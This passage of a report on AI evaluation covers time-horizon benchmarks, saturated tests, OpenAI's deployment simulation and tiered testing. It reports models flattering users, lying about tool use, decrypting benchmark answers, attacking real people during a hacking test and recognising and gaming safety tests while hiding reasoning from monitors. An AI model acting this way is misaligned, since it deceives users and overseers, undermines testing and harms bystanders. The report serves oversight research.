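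High scores on biology questions are thus poor evidence that a model can guide a beginner through the work. Low scores are more informative, provided the evaluators tried hard to elicit the ability, because a model that cannot describe a procedure correctly is unlikely to get a beginner through it. Leading models now match or beat experts on these benchmarks, so their scores can no longer provide evidence that they lack this ability.

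### Time horizons and the cost of long tasks

Hacking and software tests face the same problem, and evaluators have responded by adding longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the measure in the table above. To estimate it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

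P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people. A model may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

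This test is largely automated, and its roughly 1,000 attempts should in theory take about a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks per model. Some attempts crash and have to be restarted, and people check for cases where the model met the scoring rule without doing the task, which would otherwise inflate the score.

METR can locate a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours, with a range from 2.8 to 12.2. Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved over 80% of the tasks, and the range around its estimated horizon of 12 hours extended to 60. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

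METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out in November 2026. It added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the January tasks, o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had a horizon of only about two hours. In METR's data from before the November update, the horizon had doubled about every four months. If that pace continued, a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 96 hours, more than two working weeks, and tests would need tasks at least that long.

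People would have to do those tasks too. A METR researcher's personal essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. With 96-hour tasks, this would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Many people could share the work, but new models might master the tasks before the timing was finished.

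Evaluators therefore rely partly on estimates. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to examine how much errors in the human times matter. A consistent error as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend in METR's figures is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs that model's horizon.

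The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

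Like other scores, horizons can be too low when the token budget is too small. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from about two hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster.

The same figures can be too high for everyday work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared test-based horizons with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's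 and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the test-based horizons were converted from scores on a general capability index rather than measured directly, but the direction agrees with METR's finding.

### When tests can no longer rule out an ability

Developers use capability tests mainly to show that a model is below a threshold, but a test can't show this if the model solves nearly all of it. The AI Security Institute ran into this problem with its hacking tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens.

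Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate research. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Such a survey is quick, and the researchers knew the work well, but they were judging their own employer's product. The essay notes that outsiders may understandably distrust the answer. It also predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

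A developer can also act as if the model had the ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. This makes a missed failure less likely but may restrict users unnecessarily. The laboratory trial later included Opus 4, but it had too few successes to show whether the precaution had been necessary.

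Outside evaluators increasingly combine tests with other kinds of evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR judged that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one demanding task, training a small language model more efficiently, along with a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

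A deeper investigation of AI research at Anthropic took months and gave METR much more internal information. Newsroom America reported the result as a possible doubling of the company's pace of AI progress. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk but cannot check most of the evidence for them.

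Anthropic has also changed what it measures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the public version of its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

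Observing the pace of research avoids the problem of saturated tests, but the evidence comes mostly from models already in use inside the company. A developer can still respond if the change is gradual, for example by restricting what those models may do. The method does not work for biological weapons, because the developer would have to wait for someone to use the model to cause harm.

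## Predicting behaviour after release from past conversations

A model without dangerous capabilities can still treat its users badly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that had done well in the company's tests turned out to flatter and encourage people in ways that raised safety concerns. OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast such behaviour by having the new model replay past conversations before its release.

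### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, which was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update passed its review.

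The review combined quick checks with slower ones. Automated offline tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

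OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests also use those ratings. Training may therefore have pushed the model towards what the trial measured. The A/B test was itself a proxy for what was good for users, whereas Schultzberg treats it as the slow test that a quick one has to predict. OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone caused the problem together.

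By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. A sycophancy test should catch this failure if it happens again, but it won't catch other kinds that nobody has thought to test for.

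### Replaying past conversations

Most tests before release provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, argue Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI. The prompts are too few, too unlike real ones and too easy to recognise as tests. The paper's alternative, deployment simulation, has six steps:

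1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind.
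5. Count how often the grader flags the simulated replies. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Unlike a benchmark, a random sample of past conversations contains harmful requests about as often as real use does, so if the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, that rate is the forecast for use after release.

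The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The test of this method used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of behaviour tracked, eleven concerned content such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and the other nine included making up facts and lying about the use of tools. The data came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file.

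### What the forecasts got right

A developer may first want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They covered nine categories of content over three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. In the other 14, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

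Three of the six errors made with the hard prompts involved extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts on that subject, so the test was saturated and could not detect the three changes that occurred in real use. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4.

The simulation also forecasts how often each behaviour occurs. Across the 20 categories and three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecast would correlate well with the real rates even if it captured only that some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, made up facts 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for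 reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Reusing the last model's rates takes no extra work, so a forecasting method is worth running only if it predicts better than those rates do. In the main comparison that Williams and colleagues preregistered, the simulation did not predict better. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test showed no sign of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The method is thus most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, but the developer doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

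The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

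The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

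The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. One of the underestimates was for emotional over-reliance, which OpenAI had named as a concern about the sycophantic update of April 2025. The simulation forecast a slight fall in that category, but the real rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They did not clearly beat either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or estimates from the hard prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the real rates, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. These did better against both the previous model's rates (p = 0.20) and the hard-prompt estimates (p = 0.006).

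The team then found two mistakes in the baseline figures, including a rate for fabricated facts of 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them moved the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the second p-value as confirmation that the simulation beats the hard prompts. The forecasts for the earlier models were also retrospective. The evidence is therefore encouraging, but the team has yet to show that the improved method works on an unreleased model.

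### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people's conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 replay both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's.

Suppose a new model shows a behaviour 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but only 10 times per 100,000 when it replays those same conversations in a simulated environment. Because the conversations are the same, the simulated environment causes this error of a factor of 4. If the rate is 8 per 100,000 when the new model replays the old model's conversations, the change in conversations multiplies the error by 1.25, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. The two errors can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

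For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the real service. They have since corrected this. If they are right about the cause, that is good news, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

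This analysis needs the new model's own conversations, so nobody can do it before release. But a developer already knows the current model's real rates, so it could look for the same kind of error in advance by having that model replay its own conversations.

Conversations change even while the model stays the same. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might work better.

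Agents are harder to simulate because one working on code may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and services as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

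A model that compared a simulated record with the real one initially picked the simulation as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. However, GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and people or other models might detect differences that it missed.

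### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023–24. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

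Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. The graders used that reasoning to judge behaviours such as deception, and without it the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

In follow-up work, OpenAI found that predictions based on WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Because the categories differed in frequency by a factor of up to 10,000, this is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show that one release is slightly safer than another. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because all of its conversations were with ChatGPT.

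### Why rare and severe harms still need stress tests

The audit step is meant to find failures that nobody has listed, as was the case with sycophancy in April 2025. The only example so far of it working is calculator hacking, the one significant new problem that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT across these releases. In a retrospective check, their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would find rarer behaviours.

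The audit has a detection limit even if it works as intended. Williams and colleagues assume it finds any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allow for up to ten new behaviours and accept a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. After release, they audited roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. In a sample of that size, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average and have about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so on these assumptions any new behaviour was rarer than 0.00286%. A simulation with 200,000 conversations, about as many as the team had from each earlier model, would have a limit of 0.01%.

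A rate of 0.00286% means 28,600 cases in a billion replies. That may be tolerable for a flaw like calculator hacking, but even one case of help with a biological weapon could be too many. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers could oversample risky conversations and correct for it, much as the methods for estimating rare failures do, but this would not fully solve the problem.

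Past conversations contain only what people asked of earlier models. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not, few people will have asked for it in those conversations. Attackers will also adapt to the new model once they have it, and simulated replies to old messages cannot show what they would try. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red teaming.

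### When a model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues also wanted to reduce evaluation awareness, which can make a failure rate look much too low. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a test's prompts as test prompts and answers them safely, but gives harmful answers to 2% of the rest. The measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the rate among users whose requests don't look like tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed.

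Models can also recognise quick capability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way overstates how well the model can search.

More realistic tests don't guarantee accurate predictions either. During a hacking evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count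 bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether a record came from a test. They checked how often the model's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also counted cases of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the answer.

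| Measure | Ordinary tests | Deployment simulation | Real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copy judges the record to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The ordinary tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for scheming and cheating. The copies seem to have recognised these tests mainly by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The 5% of real conversations they mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

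The rates for ordinary tests vary a lot. The 26.8% is for a group of 15 scheming tests, but more than half of the records came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 44% of that test's records, but in none of the records from eight of the other 14 tests. The simulation's low rates may not hold for a new model, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote them, and it might notice that they are not its own.

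Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Evaluators therefore can't correct a score by assuming that behaviour after release must be worse.

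In some cases, though, models do behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study used one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

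Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both inside the model and in its written reasoning. With this method, it found that such awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot adjust for any distortion in the audit results.

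Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being evaluated, so the figure does not measure how often its behaviour changed.

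The same findings suggest that awareness may also become harder to measure. Many current measures rely on a model's written reasoning, as do the graders that look for deception in deployment simulation. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could also solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the figure was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

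OpenAI said in the same month that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use avoids the cues that can reveal an artificial test.

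## Quick tests for every model, thorough tests for some

Large developers release and update models too often to test each one thoroughly, so many use some form of tiered evaluation. A worrying result on a quick test, or a large enough change in the model, triggers the thorough tests. If the trigger misses a dangerous model, that model may reach the public before anyone has examined it closely.

### OpenAI's two tiers

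OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold in biology, for example, could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger, so the company needs safeguards even during development.

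Every model that the policy covers first gets "scalable evaluations", which are automated proxies for these abilities, each with an indicative threshold. A high score on a capability test is a cause for concern, so a model "fails" by reaching the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or an investigation by outsiders.

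If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model on the quick tests alone and recommend no further action. If the scores are high, it can also skip the deep dive, treat the model as dangerous and require safeguards. In either case, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI tries to make the quick tests demanding by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them doesn't prove the model has it.

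OpenAI chose this design mainly for speed. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and automated tests can keep up with that pace. The deep dives check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows the tiers in use. In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules, without waiting for a firm answer.

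OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, describes the further testing. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that it had reached the Critical level. The further testing confirmed the quick tests' alarm, so this case provides no evidence about how often quick tests wrongly clear a model.

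OpenAI's response to Astra also differed from its written policy. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run for longer and continued smaller runs under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would "evolve", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed the company's newest models against them.

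### What triggers a closer look elsewhere

Anthropic used to decide which models needed thorough tests mainly by how much they had changed. Version 2 of its policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model to get one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

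The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it once finished its tests three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Rushed elicitation tends to make a model look less capable than it is, so a longer interval can make the tests safer if evaluators use the time well, although a sceptic could object that the company missed a deadline and responded by doubling it.

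Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. This became harder to establish. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such decisions were becoming more subjective than it would like. By then it had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so a model's general ability was enough to trigger the deeper analysis even if the company judged the model to be below the threshold.

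Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. According to Blockchain News's summary of the reasoning for biology, models did so well on most quick tests that the company could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models came out before the trials finished.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July relies on Risk Reports, which cover many models at once. These appear every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the policy also provides for updates on individual models between reports. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports do not replace the capability tests and system card for each release.

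Google DeepMind and Microsoft use test scores as triggers. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. It sets this threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a model should not get from one to the other between rounds of tests. For example, if a model's score rises 2 points each month and the tests are three months apart, the threshold has to be at least 6 points below the dangerous level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and plans a response.

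Microsoft's February 2025 policy starts with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It treats high scores as "leading indicators" of dangerous abilities, and models with high scores get a deeper assessment. This could catch a danger that no specific test covers. However, a model specialised in biology might be dangerous without doing well on general benchmarks.

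| Developer | Quick tests | What leads to a deeper assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Automated tests of dangerous abilities | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Preliminary tests | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements, since the last full assessment |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Capability tests at release | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates on individual models in between |
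| Google DeepMind | Early warning evaluations | A score at the alert threshold |
| Microsoft | Benchmarks of general ability | Leading indicators of a dangerous ability |

A trigger based on a quick test's score is only as reliable as the test. A trigger based on computing power or elapsed time still works when the quick test is bad, but it will send some harmless models to thorough testing and miss a model that became dangerous through a small change. A developer could use both kinds and run the thorough tests whenever either is met.

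### What tiers save and what they miss

Suppose a developer makes 100 releases, of which 10 would fail a thorough test. The quick test takes 2 days and the thorough one 40. The quick test has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 8 of the 10 bad models) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 81 of the 90 good ones). It therefore flags 8 + 9 = 17 models and misses 2. The average testing time per release is

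2 + 0.17 × 40 = 8.8 days.

A lower indicative threshold would flag more models. If it raised the sensitivity to 95% and reduced the specificity to 70%, the quick test would flag 9.5 bad models and 27 good ones on average.

| Scheme | Thorough tests per 100 releases | Missed failures | Average days per release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers, original threshold | 17 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Tiers, lower threshold | 36.5 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
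| Thorough test for every release | 100 | 0 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold adds 780 days of testing per 100 releases and catches 1.5 more bad models, or 520 days per model. Giving every release the thorough test adds another 2,340 days and catches the remaining 0.5, or 4,680 days per model. A developer could reasonably lower the threshold without thoroughly testing every release. But testing them all might be justified if a single missed failure could help someone make a biological weapon.

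The delays are much less even than the averages suggest. With the original threshold, 83 releases take 2 days and 17 take 42 days, and the developer doesn't know in advance how long the next one will take. A company that has already announced a release date has a strong reason to hope for the shorter delay.

Tiers also save less time as models become more dangerous. If 50 of the 100 releases would fail the thorough test, the original threshold flags 45 releases and misses 10 of those 50, and the average testing time rises to 20 days.

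The threshold also has to allow for attackers getting a higher score out of the model than the evaluators did. This allowance is usually called a *safety buffer*, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 policy, objects that OpenAI does not mention one. OpenAI accepts that its results are lower bounds, but the test is meant to find an upper bound. If a score of 60% would mean that a model is dangerous, and attackers with better tools could get 15 points more out of it than the evaluators did, the indicative threshold should be 45%.

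According to the commentary, OpenAI has rushed tests to avoid delaying a release. The author would rather it kept a good buffer and left some testing until later than hurried through every test. OpenAI's 2026 document refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives an example: the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The document doesn't give a size for the margins, so outsiders can't judge whether they are large enough.

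### Failures that nobody counts

A developer that uses tiers tends to overestimate how good its quick test is. In the first scheme above, 17 models get the thorough test, and 8 of them fail it. The quick test had flagged all 8, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, although it is 80%. The two failures it missed are among the 83 models that nobody tested further.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. For example, if only patients who screen positive get a biopsy, doctors never find the cancers that the screening missed.

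The bias can also lead a developer to change the threshold in the wrong direction. The developer sees nine thorough tests that found nothing and no missed failures, so the quick test seems too strict. If the developer relaxes it, fewer models get the thorough test and false alarms fall, but the missed failures remain invisible. Experience after release may eventually reveal a common problem, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model could help with a weapon, at least until someone uses it that way.

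Schultzberg's proposed remedy for product tests would work here too. A random share of the models that pass the quick test would also get the thorough one. Auditing 10% of the 83 models that pass out of every 100 releases would add 8.3 thorough tests, which take 332 days in total, or about 3.3 days per release. This would raise the average testing time per release to 12.1 days, still less than a third of the time needed to test every release thoroughly.

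If the choice is random, each missed failure in the audit represents about ten among all the passing models. But with so few audits, the estimate is very rough. The chance that the audit includes at least one of the two missed failures is only 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If it includes one, we estimate ten missed failures and a sensitivity of 8/18, or 44%. If it includes none, the estimated sensitivity stays at 100%. Even eight clean audits would not rule out that 30% of the passing models are bad, since the chance of eight clean audits would then be 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

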